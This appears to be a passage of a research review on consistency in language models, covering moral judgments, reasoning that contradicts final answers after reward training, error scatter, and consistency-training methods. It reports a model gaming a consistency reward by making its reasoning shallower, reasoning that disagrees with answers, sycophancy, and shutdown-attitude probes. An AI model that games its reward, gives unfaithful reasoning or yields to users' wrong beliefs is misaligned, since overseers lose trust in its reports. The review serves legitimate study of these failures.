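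Eleven of the twelve models did even worse when both options were the same portfolio than they did on the axiom Buchanan and Foster call the weakest. They should have picked each letter half the time, but most nearly always picked the same one. This habit is harmless when the options are identical, but it can decide a close choice. The high transitivity scores come from averaging each comparison over both orders, which a user who asks only once doesn't do.

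### Moral verdicts with and without thinking

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, three times each, with thinking on and off. Ten scenarios came in two wordings. Another ten came in three versions that differed in a detail about a person, such as nationality, religion or criminal history.

| Model | Average thinking, in tokens | Same verdict in both wordings, out of 10 (off → on) | Verdict varied with the person, out of 10 (off → on) | Verdicts changed by thinking |
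|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 10 → 9 | 1 → 1 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 9 → 9 | 2 → 1 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 9 → 9 | 1 → 1 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 10 → 9 | 3 → 1 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 10 → 10 | 2 → 1 | 9% |

The models were already very consistent between wordings without thinking, and thinking didn't help. Across all five models, 48 of 50 pairs matched without thinking and 46 matched with it. With only ten pairs per model, a difference of one pair could easily be chance.

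Verdicts varied less with details about the person when the models were thinking. They changed in five of 50 cases, down from nine without thinking. Three models improved (DeepSeek, GPT-5.5 and, according to the paper's discussion but not its results section, Qwen3.5), and the other two stayed the same. This is encouraging, but the difference is only four cases. A changed verdict also isn't always a mistake, because a person's criminal history may matter to some moral questions.

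The thinking modes differ between companies. Claude's thinking averaged 33 tokens, about the length of a sentence, and Gemini's "off" setting still allowed a little reasoning. All five models had also had reasoning training, which may have made them more consistent even with thinking off.

Thinking hardly changed how much different models agreed with each other over all of Madur's scenarios. Madur reports that it brought them closer together on 21 disputed scenarios, where the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But Madur selected those scenarios because the models had disagreed about them with thinking off, so any second measurement would probably have shown less disagreement, just as students picked for an unusually bad test score tend to do better on the next test. Consistent with this, new disagreements appeared in four of the scenarios where the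 models had been unanimous.

### Ranking moral principles

A model can give the same verdict on two paraphrases and still rank wrongs inconsistently. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do large language models rank moral values?* by describing violations of two moral principles in each question and asking models which was worse. The seven principles tested were physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

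Wasson and colleagues used seven principles, which make 21 pairs. They wrote six sets of questions at different levels of severity and presented each set in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each of five models. The models answered without reasoning, and the researchers read the probability of each answer from the first token. They then checked three conditions.

| Condition | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
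|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the more likely answer to every pair | 36 |
| One ranking predicts every answer with at least 90 percent probability | 8 |
| The probabilities could come from a mixture of rankings | 13 |

The third condition allows a model's judgments to vary, but only in ways that a mixture of rankings could produce. If a model always judges A worse than B, and B worse than C, every ranking in the mixture must rank A as worse than C. The model must then judge A worse than C every time, so a model that does so only half the time fails the condition.

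GPT-5.2 did best, fitting a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, 6 of them decisively. DeepSeek-V3.2 fitted a single ranking in 9 sets, but never decisively.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the answers fit a single ranking. That is far above chance, although Wasson and colleagues consider the results poor. A model that answered all 21 pairs at random would fit a single ranking about once in 400 tries. The result may not be much worse than the one for investments, because a set fails if even one of its 35 possible groups of three principles forms a cycle. If only 1.5 percent of groups were cycles, and they occurred independently, about 41 percent of sets would fail, close to the 40 percent that did. This is only a rough guide because the groups overlap.

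The effect of presentation order is more worrying. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the two situations in every question changed the model's ranking or the way it failed to have one. In one set, Grok 4.1 ranked violations of physical care first and loyalty last, then almost completely reversed the ranking when the situations were swapped. A preference for whichever situation came first could produce such a reversal. If the questions always listed the principles in the same order, a model that always picked the first situation would appear to have a perfect ranking. Some of the 36 successes may therefore reflect position rather than moral priorities.

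When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in their separate sets, so averaging hid inconsistency between sets. Human raters also judged the care violations more severe than the loyalty violations in every set, so the apparent priority of care may partly reflect judgments of severity.

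Reasoning might make these rankings more stable, but the study can't test this because its method requires the answer to be the first token.

### Reasoning about matters of taste

Developers can still reward a model on questions with no objective answer if they treat people's opinions as the answer key. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used four yes-or-no tasks from Netflix, such as judging whether a user's request breaks sensitivity guidelines or whether a suggested title suits the request. They measured agreement with human labels, not consistency, so their results show only whether reasoning helps a model match people's judgments.

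Dong and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models without reasoning, with reasoning, and with reasoning after GRPO training that rewarded the correct label. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on "yes" and "no" cases and has a maximum of 1.

| Task | Qwen2.5: no reasoning | With reasoning | After GRPO | Mistral: no reasoning | With reasoning | After GRPO |
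|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of request | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.707 | 0.724 | 0.765 |
| Sensitivity of reply | 0.561 | 0.520 | 0.493 | 0.555 | 0.646 | 0.672 |
| Quality of reply text | 0.458 | 0.512 | 0.558 | 0.402 | 0.465 | 0.490 |
| Quality of suggested title | 0.544 | 0.539 | 0.519 | 0.505 | 0.518 | 0.535 |

Reasoning raised Mistral's scores on all four tasks and Qwen's on two, but slightly lowered a leading proprietary model's scores on three. Training with GRPO then raised Mistral's scores on every task but lowered Qwen's on three, even though the reward came from the tasks themselves.

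Dong and colleagues blame Qwen's heavy training in mathematics, which they think left it with a rigid style of reasoning. A comparison of two models that differ in many ways can't establish that. The reward may also have been a poor match for the score. If 90 percent of the right answers were "no", a model that always answered "no" would earn 90 percent of the reward but a macro-F1 of only 0.47.

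Qwen's reasoning also shrank during GRPO, from about 300 tokens to 170 on the first task, and its score there ended almost exactly where it had been without reasoning. Guessing the label quickly seems to have earned as much reward as reasoning about it, so training gradually shortened the reasoning. Dong and colleagues also tried a bonus for longer reasoning, given only if the answer was right and the reasoning stayed under a length limit. With this bonus, Qwen's responses grew to about 980 tokens and its score on the first task rose to 0.851. On the suggested-title task, the bonus raised its score to 0.572, higher than before training, either with or without reasoning.

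## When reasoning contradicts the answer, and when repeated attempts disagree

Training that rewards correct answers can leave a model inconsistent even on the kinds of problems it was trained on. Its written reasoning may lead to one answer while it submits another, or it may answer differently when asked the same question again. If RLVR doesn't remove these failures in the domains where it rewards correct answers, it is less likely to make a model consistent in general.

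### What a reward on answers leaves unchecked

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) describe a response from a model that answers questions about images. The model derived X = −11 in its reasoning but gave 10 as its final answer. The response earned the full reward because 10 was correct.

Training can even reward a mismatch between reasoning and answer. If a model's reasoning produces a value that isn't among the options in a multiple-choice question, giving that value gets no reward, but picking the nearest option might. Jia and colleagues found this pattern in the multiple-choice responses, where the reasoning often reached one value and the model then chose the letter of another.

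A model may hardly need its reasoning to answer questions about images. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five open models that other groups had made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images and text, with reinforcement learning. They replaced the reasoning with a stock phrase, so that the model had to answer at once. In 25 comparisons on spatial questions, accuracy never fell by more than 2.25 points, and it sometimes rose. If a model can get most answers directly from the image, its reasoning can be wrong without reducing its reward much.

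### The same model under two rewards

Jia and colleagues used GRPO to train copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same set of visual problems. One copy received the usual reward for a correct final answer. For another, they adjusted that reward according to how a second language model, gpt-oss-20b, ranked the reasoning in all the correct responses to a problem. If one response ranked first, two tied in the middle and one ranked last, the first gained half a point, the last lost half a point and the other two kept their ordinary reward. Wrong answers still earned nothing.

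They tested the models on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks of mathematics and general visual reasoning. A language model judged whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer.

| Training | Accuracy, open-ended | Mismatch, open-ended | Accuracy, multiple choice | Mismatch, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.8% | 1.76% | 51.8% | 5.88% |
| RLVR | 44.7% | 14.71% | 55.8% | 20.40% |
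| RLVR with ranked reasoning | 44.7% | 2.75% | 58.7% | 3.12% |

On the open-ended questions, the two trained copies were equally accurate, but the one trained with ordinary RLVR produced more than five times as many mismatches as the other. Training could therefore improve the answers without causing the extra mismatches.

On the 510 open-ended questions, mismatches between the reasoning and the final answer rose from 9 to 75 under ordinary RLVR. The final answer was wrong in 59 of the 75, so most mismatches were not cases where the model reasoned badly but still answered correctly. The model seems to have learned to answer somewhat independently of what it had written, and it did so more often when its answer was wrong.

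Some of the 75 may be mistakes by the judge. Jia and colleagues found that it had trouble when a model reversed its conclusion late in a response with only a brief correction, and late reversals were common among the open-ended mismatches. The judge also had no access to the images. Some multiple-choice questions had pictures as options, so the judge had to compare a description in the reasoning with only a letter in the answer, and it sometimes wrongly reported a conflict. The open-ended results are therefore more reliable. Both kinds of error could also occur before training, so they probably don't account for most of the rise.

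The choice of training problems also mattered. Jia and colleagues trained the same starting model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems without images, and rewarded only final answers. Mismatches on the visual tests fell from 5.04 to 3.44 percent, and accuracy rose from 49.1 to 52.0 percent. This is a rare measured case of consistency improving outside the training domain.

A likely reason is that the model can solve GSM8K problems by reasoning correctly, so its right answers rarely come with reasoning that contradicts them. In the training logs, the judge flagged at most 0.4 percent of the GSM8K responses, compared with 6.2 to 10.8 percent of the responses to visual problems. Rewarding correct answers on GSM8K therefore almost always reinforces good reasoning. However, the two data sets differ in more than images, and the effect varies between runs. In this comparison, the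 model trained on visual problems ended with a mismatch rate of 8.24 percent, while the one in the main experiment reached 19 percent.

### Over the course of training

Mismatches in the main experiment built up late, rising from about 6 percent of all test questions after 60 training steps to 19 percent after 140. Jia and colleagues also tracked a stricter accuracy score, which counts a correct answer only if the reasoning supports it. It peaked at about 51 percent within the first 30 steps, then fell back to 47 percent, almost exactly its starting level. Ordinary accuracy improved steadily, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the decline.

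In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) followed four Qwen vision models with 2 to 7 billion parameters through RLVR on spatial questions, mathematics and visual puzzles. They collected about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late stages of training and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether the reasoning and answer in each one agreed. Mismatches occurred at every stage and often became more common as training continued. They were rarer on spatial questions than on mathematics and puzzles, which take more steps.

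When the reasoning and the final answer disagreed, the answer was right more often than the reasoning's conclusion. For example, a model asked whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera reasoned that the trailer was closer, then correctly answered that the cone was. On one puzzle test, the reasoning of the trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to support its answer in 16.5 percent of responses, and more than three quarters of those answers were right. Jia and colleagues found that the reasoning's conclusion was right more often, so which of the two is more reliable probably depends on the task.

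Cao and colleagues also count a response as a mismatch if its reasoning never reaches a conclusion. The smallest model had a mismatch rate of 100 percent on the same puzzle test, yet got 51 percent of the answers right. Its reasoning probably reached no conclusion, rather than contradicting every answer. On MathVision, a mathematics test, their tables imply two different mismatch rates for the same model, 15.8 percent and 60.7 percent, perhaps because only one figure includes responses without a readable answer. They did not measure the models before training, so their results show that RLVR does not eliminate mismatches, but not whether it causes them.

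Zhao and colleagues also found that as accuracy rose in their own training runs, the models' reasoning contradicted their answers more often. Proprietary models were more consistent. Their reasoning usually agreed with their answers, even when the researchers added a misleading caption or inserted an incorrect opening into the reasoning, and it often mentioned the misleading text. The growing inconsistency is therefore avoidable, but outsiders can't tell which part of the proprietary training prevents it.

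### Planted errors in language models

Evidence from models that handle only text is less direct. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on seven kinds of task, including mathematics, code, law and judging whether a scientific paper should be accepted. They call a response stance-consistent if its reasoning, explanation (if any) and answer all take the same position. A later part may depart from an earlier one only if it identifies the step it rejects and justifies the change.

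They also wrote a false line of reasoning for each question, placed it at the start of the model's thinking and let the model continue. A model passed a question if it met three conditions:

- Its ordinary response was stance-consistent.
- Its response after the planted reasoning was stance-consistent.
- The planted reasoning changed the stance of either its reasoning or its answer.

The faithfulness score is the share of questions the model passed, counting only those where the planted reasoning disagreed with its own. For two families of models, Han and colleagues compared versions released after different stages of training.

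| Released version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| SFT only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not tested |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after SFT lowered the score by 14 points in one family and 10 in the other. Han and colleagues suggest that SFT trains a model to reproduce a whole coherent response, while reinforcement learning pays mainly for the layout and the final answer. But reinforcement learning applied directly to the MiMo base model barely changed its score, which their explanation doesn't predict. (That version also met the conditions for inclusion on fewer questions, so the comparison is rough.)

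The score only partly measures consistency. Most failures were contradictions that appeared after the researchers planted the false reasoning, and contradictions in ordinary responses were comparatively rare. Under the third condition, a model fails if it spots the planted error, explains it and returns to its original answer, because its stance hasn't changed. Reinforcement learning can teach models to catch their own mistakes, so some of the drop could reflect a useful skill. Han and colleagues report that this condition caused fewer failures than contradictions did, so it is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

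The average score across the 12 models was lowest in the domains that developers most often reward, at 24 percent for code and 28 percent for mathematics. It was 70 percent for law. Han and colleagues think this is because a model has to correct a calculation error to reach the right answer, and often does so without mentioning it, whereas a legal argument can continue from a doubtful premise.

Rewarding the appearance of careful reasoning probably wouldn't make models more consistent. Han and colleagues scored responses from four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using a reward for visible reasoning steps from Open-R1, an open reproduction of R1. Stance-consistent responses averaged 0.63 and inconsistent ones 0.67.

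### Steady mistakes and scattered ones

Even if a model's reasoning always supports its answer, the model can reach a different answer on another attempt. Hägele and colleagues measure this with error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts. One way to calculate it is to write each answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and average the lists over all attempts. The squared distance from that average to the list for the right answer is bias². The average squared distance from each attempt's list to the average is the variance.

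Suppose the right answer is A and a model answers A six times in ten and B four times. The average is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Then

bias² = (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32

variance = 0.6 × (0.4² + 0.4²) + 0.4 × (0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.48

The total error is 0.80, and 60 percent of it is variance. The table compares this model with two others.

| Answers in ten attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Chance that two new attempts match |
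|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| A six times, B four times | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 52% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 82% |

The model in the last row scores highest because its few remaining errors are nearly all scatter. (The main results on multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic version of the formula, which gave the same overall pattern.)

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about a model's attitude to things like being shut down, and SWE-bench, in which a model fixes real software bugs. For SWE-bench, they recorded which automatic tests each of 30 attempts passed.

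The researchers grouped the questions by how much reasoning a model wrote on average, or by how many actions it took, and calculated error-incoherence for each group. On every task, error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. When Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected, it switched between the two options on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example for its unusually high variance. In open-ended versions of such questions, the meaning of the replies also generally varied more as the reasoning got longer.

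### Is longer reasoning the cause?

Much of the published criticism of the paper concerned its measure. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model almost never goes wrong, yet nearly all its error counts as incoherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of Hägele's co-authors, replied that the measure describes what errors look like when they happen, not how often they happen or how consistent a model's successful attempts are. In another reply, the research team proposed the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency" and conceded that the study hadn't measured other kinds of coherence, such as whether the errors within a single response fit together.

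The criticism is fair for comparisons in which total error shrinks, as it usually does when models grow. It applies less to the result on reasoning length. On the science questions, bias and variance both rose as the reasoning got longer, and variance rose faster. The attempts therefore varied more in absolute terms, not only as a share of total error.

Long reasoning is also a sign of a hard question. A commenter on RobertM's post called the finding trivial because any model makes more mistakes on harder tasks. But a model can make more mistakes without its answers varying more. If it misunderstands a difficult topic, it could give the same wrong answer every time, and its error would then be almost entirely bias.

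Hägele and colleagues held difficulty fixed by comparing attempts at the same question. They split the attempts into a shorter half and a longer half, and calculated error-incoherence for each. Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, though accuracy was about the same. They found a similar result when they split attempts at SWE-bench tasks by the number of actions.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for this result. A short plausible argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support several. The extra scatter would then come from the questions, not the models. Hägele and colleagues' data can't rule this out. A model may also write more when it is undecided, so the length could be a result of the scatter rather than its cause.

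Their test of reasoning budgets suggests that extra reasoning does not itself make errors more incoherent. When they raised how much reasoning a model was allowed or told to do, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This is compatible with Althoubi's finding that a model's wrong answers matched more often with thinking switched on. The fall in incoherence was much smaller than the gap between long and short attempts at the same question, so an unusually long response is still a warning sign even though asking for more reasoning is not a mistake.

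Averaging attempts reduces the scatter more reliably. Hägele and colleagues sampled 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the model that answered A six times in ten, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.27. Most of the remaining error would be bias. Averaging also can't undo actions an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

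*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure pools at least three failures with different causes and remedies. A developer therefore can't tell from a high score what to fix.

### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions, but on the hardest it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Bias shrank with size at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hard questions, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error there.

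RobertM points out that larger Gemma 3 models from Google had less incoherent errors on four of the five groups of questions, and only slightly more incoherent errors on the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein replied that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the study's three settings. One was a survey in which a few people ranked animals, institutions and AI models, and the other used tiny networks that imitated a simple optimization procedure. Neither provides much evidence about large language models. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues more fairly describe the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein considers the link between incoherence and length far more robust.

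None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The proprietary models were finished products, and the Qwen3 models differ in both training and size, since Alibaba distilled the smaller ones from larger ones. Hägele and colleagues did not calculate error-incoherence for the same model before and after RLVR. They repeated the test of model size on Gemma 3 and Llama 3, which are not reasoning models and had to be prompted to reason step by step. Gemma 3 showed much the same pattern as Qwen3, but Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Scattered errors on hard questions therefore don't depend on reasoning training, and the larger reasoning models still made them.

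## What happens when consistency itself is rewarded

Ordinary RLVR never compares a model's answers to different questions, so any consistency it produces is a by-product. Developers can also train for consistency directly, but the gain may not extend to other topics. For example, a model that has learned to make its probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1 could still contradict itself about other things.

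### Scoring answers as a set

The training has four steps:

1. Generate related questions, such as "Will it rain tomorrow?" and "Will it stay dry tomorrow?"
2. Sample an answer to each. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5.
3. Score the answers together. One possible penalty is the squared gap between their sum and 1, here (0.7 + 0.5 − 1)² = 0.04.
4. Update the model to reduce both this penalty and an ordinary measure of error.

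The measure of error keeps the model from scoring well with an uninformative answer. A model that gives 0.5 to both questions gets no consistency penalty, and neither does one that gives 0.7 and 0.3. But if it rains on 70 percent of such days, the first model has an average Brier score of 0.25 and the second has a better score of 0.21.

Pres and colleagues add a weighted consistency score to the pointwise goal, and this combined objective works the same way for any number of related questions. They also suggest two stricter versions. One allows only models that satisfy the consistency rule, and the other pulls the model towards the nearest set of answer probabilities that satisfies it. A language model could do the scoring, since checking whether two answers agree is easier than writing two that do.

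Pres and colleagues conjecture that training models on some kinds of consistency might make them more consistent in other ways, because training on some instructions made models better at following instructions in general. Their position paper has no experiments of its own, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Penalties for incoherent bets and purchases

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes specific penalties but also reports no experiments. For probabilities, the penalty is the arbitrage profit, so a developer doesn't have to list the rules of probability.

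For preferences, Andrews would give a model a budget, ask it to buy goods at various prices, and penalize choices that no utility function could explain. Suppose it has $10 each time:

| Prices | Model buys | Cost | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples $1, loaves $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $10 | $8 |
| Apples $2, loaves $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $10 | $8 |

Each time, the model could have bought the other basket and kept $2. Its first purchase implies that it prefers the basket with more bread, and its second implies the opposite. Economists measure this contradiction by shrinking the budgets on paper until it disappears. Here it disappears at 80 percent of the original budget, when the rejected basket uses up all the money. The index is therefore 0.8, and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

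A third test is whether a model's investments fit one set of beliefs and one utility function. Andrews would keep the model in the same role throughout each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that its answers as a weather forecaster should agree with its answers in another role.

Penalizing inconsistent preferences may change little in easy choices, where models may already be consistent. Andrews cites an experiment in which OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods and averaged above 0.997 for consistency, so training would need harder choices. Andrews also stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs or aims.

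### Rewarding reasoning that matches the answer

In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a consistency reward on multiple-choice questions from law and medical examinations. They first trained a model on the law questions with the usual right-or-wrong reward. Its accuracy rose, but so did the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer, from 7 to 31 percent. Jia and colleagues found the same problem in models that answer questions about images.

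Lin and colleagues then had a second model read the reasoning and list the options it endorsed. If the list was unclear or differed from the final answer, the response lost reward. The second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, needed no legal or medical knowledge, because it only had to recognize statements such as "option A is correct". Lin and colleagues still rewarded right answers, and they made easy questions harder by regrouping their options into new ones.

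The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All columns except the last two are averages over law and medicine. The last two give scores for open-ended questions, which the model did not see in training, based on how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer.

| Training | Answer right | Reasoning matches answer | Open-ended law | Open-ended medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 90.5% | 24.9 | 17.0 |
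| Right-or-wrong reward | 61.1% | 75.3% | 26.6 | 19.4 |
| With regrouped questions | 61.1% | 82.2% | 25.3 | 22.6 |
| With consistency reward | 59.3% | 91.6% | 23.6 | 18.3 |
| With both | 61.3% | 91.8% | 27.2 | 22.6 |

The consistency reward avoided the damage that ordinary reinforcement learning did, but it left the model only about a point more consistent than before any training.

The full method scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on the open-ended questions, and Lin and colleagues present this as evidence that the method generalizes. The consistency reward probably didn't cause the improvement. Without the regrouped questions, the reward led to lower open-ended scores than ordinary reinforcement learning in both subjects, and in medicine, regrouping alone did as well as the full method. The open-ended scores also measure overlap with a reference answer, not consistency.

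The evidence for transfer between question formats is better. Lin and colleagues rewrote the test questions in two ways, either asking about each option separately or mixing options from different questions. On these versions, reasoning matched the answer in 85.8 percent of the untrained model's responses, 74.8 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 92.3 percent after training with the consistency reward alone. The tests still measured the match between reasoning and answer that the reward targeted, on the same subjects used in training. They did not test whether a model trained on law became more consistent in other fields.

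The model also started to game the reward when they skipped a short stage before the main training that normally taught it to discuss the options one at a time. Its reasoning became much shorter and more superficial, which left the checker less to find fault with. Smaller checkers also missed more inconsistencies. The 7-billion-parameter checker caught 94 percent of those that a much larger model had identified, while a 1.5-billion-parameter checker caught only 40 percent.

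### Repairing a set of forecasts

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (November 2026) trains a second model, a supervisor, to correct the forecasts of a forecasting model that is left unchanged. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes three kinds of related questions, which cover the opposite event, a full list of alternatives, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. The forecasting model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with access to web search, forecasts each event separately and gives its reasons. The supervisor, an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, reads all the forecasts and reasons in the group and produces a new probability for each event.

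The training minimizes

0.33 × Brier score + 0.33 × consistency penalty + 0.34 × squared change from the original forecasts

The last term discourages the supervisor from moving forecasts further than necessary. The Brier score covers only the original questions because most of the generated ones have no recorded outcome.

A simpler repair is projection, which calculates the smallest total change that makes the forecasts consistent. Suppose GPT-5.1 gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least 5 percent. Any win by at least 5 percent is also a win by at least 1 percent, so the second chance can't be higher than the first. Projection moves both forecasts to 45 percent. If the true chances were 40 and 30 percent, this would make a correct forecast wrong to improve a bad one. The total squared error would still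 fall, from 0.040 to 0.025, but a user who cared only about the first question would be worse off. The supervisor can instead read the reasons and judge which forecast has better support.

The next table shows changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts on 1,587 questions released after the training period. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Sums that should equal 1 | Chains of events |
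|---|---|---|---|
| Trained supervisor | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told the rules and asked to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Supervisor trained without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Supervisor without GPT-5.1's reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |

Projection removed every violation but improved accuracy much less than the supervisor did. When asked to reconcile its own forecasts, GPT-5.1 also removed every violation, but its forecasts became less accurate. Most of the supervisor's gain in accuracy came from reading the reasons, since without them it did about as well as projection. Training the supervisor with a consistency penalty made the forecasts more consistent but had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

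Even without the penalty, the supervisor removed between a third and a half of the violations. This fits the result for OpenForecaster-8B, whose forecasts became somewhat more coherent after training that rewarded only accuracy. But averaging ten forecasts had a similar effect, so many of the original contradictions were probably noise.

The supervisor was tested only on the three relations used in training, and it always received the related questions together. The results therefore don't show whether it would satisfy other rules, such as those for conditional probabilities. The training didn't change GPT-5.1 itself, so a user who asked it the same questions in separate chats would get the same contradictions as before.

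### Learning from a coherent teacher

A model can also learn from coherent examples, without any score for consistency. Betz and Richardson (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*. They trained small models on artificial text, and further training on text the models had generated gradually made the models' degrees of belief more coherent.

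Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a program that follows Bayes' rule to teach language models. In their main task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user with hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. The user then reveals the right choice, and this repeats for five rounds. If the user picks a flight that is both the cheapest and the shortest, the program allows for a preference for low prices or for short flights until a later choice shows which is more likely. Language models without this training often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option, according to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*.

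Qiu and colleagues used SFT to train some copies of three models on the program's recommendations and others on the user's actual choices. They then tested all the copies on new sets of flights after five rounds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

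The program itself scored 81 percent. Its guesses were often wrong in the early rounds, yet models learned more from training on them than from training on the right answers. This is probably because an assistant can't know the right answer in the first round, so a model trained to give it learns little about how to use evidence, whereas the program's guesses are based on the evidence so far. The guesses also come from one set of beliefs, so they are consistent with each other even though SFT scores each one separately.

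Qiu and colleagues report that the skill carried over to variants of the flight task, to hotel recommendations and to shopping for real products online. The shopping task is too complex for an exact Bayesian program, so a developer couldn't have trained the model on such a program's guesses for that task. This is the clearest case of a gain reaching tasks outside the training data, and it did not require reinforcement learning. But every task involved learning a person's tastes from earlier choices, and the researchers measured whether the recommendations were right. Nobody has shown that these models also give coherent election forecasts or more stable moral judgments.

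In a follow-up study, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined whether the models had learned to update beliefs or only to imitate the program's choices. The Gemma model trained on the program's guesses made the same choice as the program 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the one trained on right answers. Shuffling the earlier rounds didn't significantly change either model's agreement with the program, which fits Bayes' rule, since the order of the evidence shouldn't matter here.

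Tsvilodub and colleagues also read estimates of the user's preferences from the models' internal activations. When they transplanted these estimates from the model trained on guesses into the other model, its choices became more Bayesian, but still less so than those of the model trained on guesses. The training had therefore changed both the model's estimates of the user's preferences and how it used them to make a choice. The study covered only the flight task, so it doesn't show whether the same internal estimates guide choices in other tasks.

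### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Models often change a correct answer to match what the user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues treat this as a failure of consistency, because the user's opinion shouldn't affect the answer to a factual question. They sampled a model's answer to a plain question, added a remark in which the user favored a wrong answer, and trained the model to still give its original answer. In a second method, they trained the model's internal activations, instead of its words, to match those for the plain question.

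The researchers trained the models on several sets of science and reasoning questions, then tested them on MMLU, a separate set covering many academic subjects. After training with the first method, Google's Gemma 3 27B resisted the user's wrong suggestion in 79.5 percent of cases, up from 67.8 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking off, the share rose from 86.0 to 89.2 percent. Accuracy on the plain MMLU questions rose by about a point for Gemma and fell by about a point for Gemini.

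The gain therefore extended to questions outside the training sets, though the paired questions were related in the same way as in training. Training on fresh answers from the model itself was important. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell from 90.3 to 66.4 percent and it became more likely to accept the user's suggestion.

The method has no answer key and relies on the model already behaving well on the plain question. If the model's answer to that question is wrong, training teaches it to repeat the mistake whatever the user believes.

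### How agreement settles on the wrong answer

Suppose a yes-or-no question has the right answer "yes", and a model says so in 40 percent of its attempts. A developer samples three answers and trains the model on whichever is more common. The chance that most of the three are right is

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352

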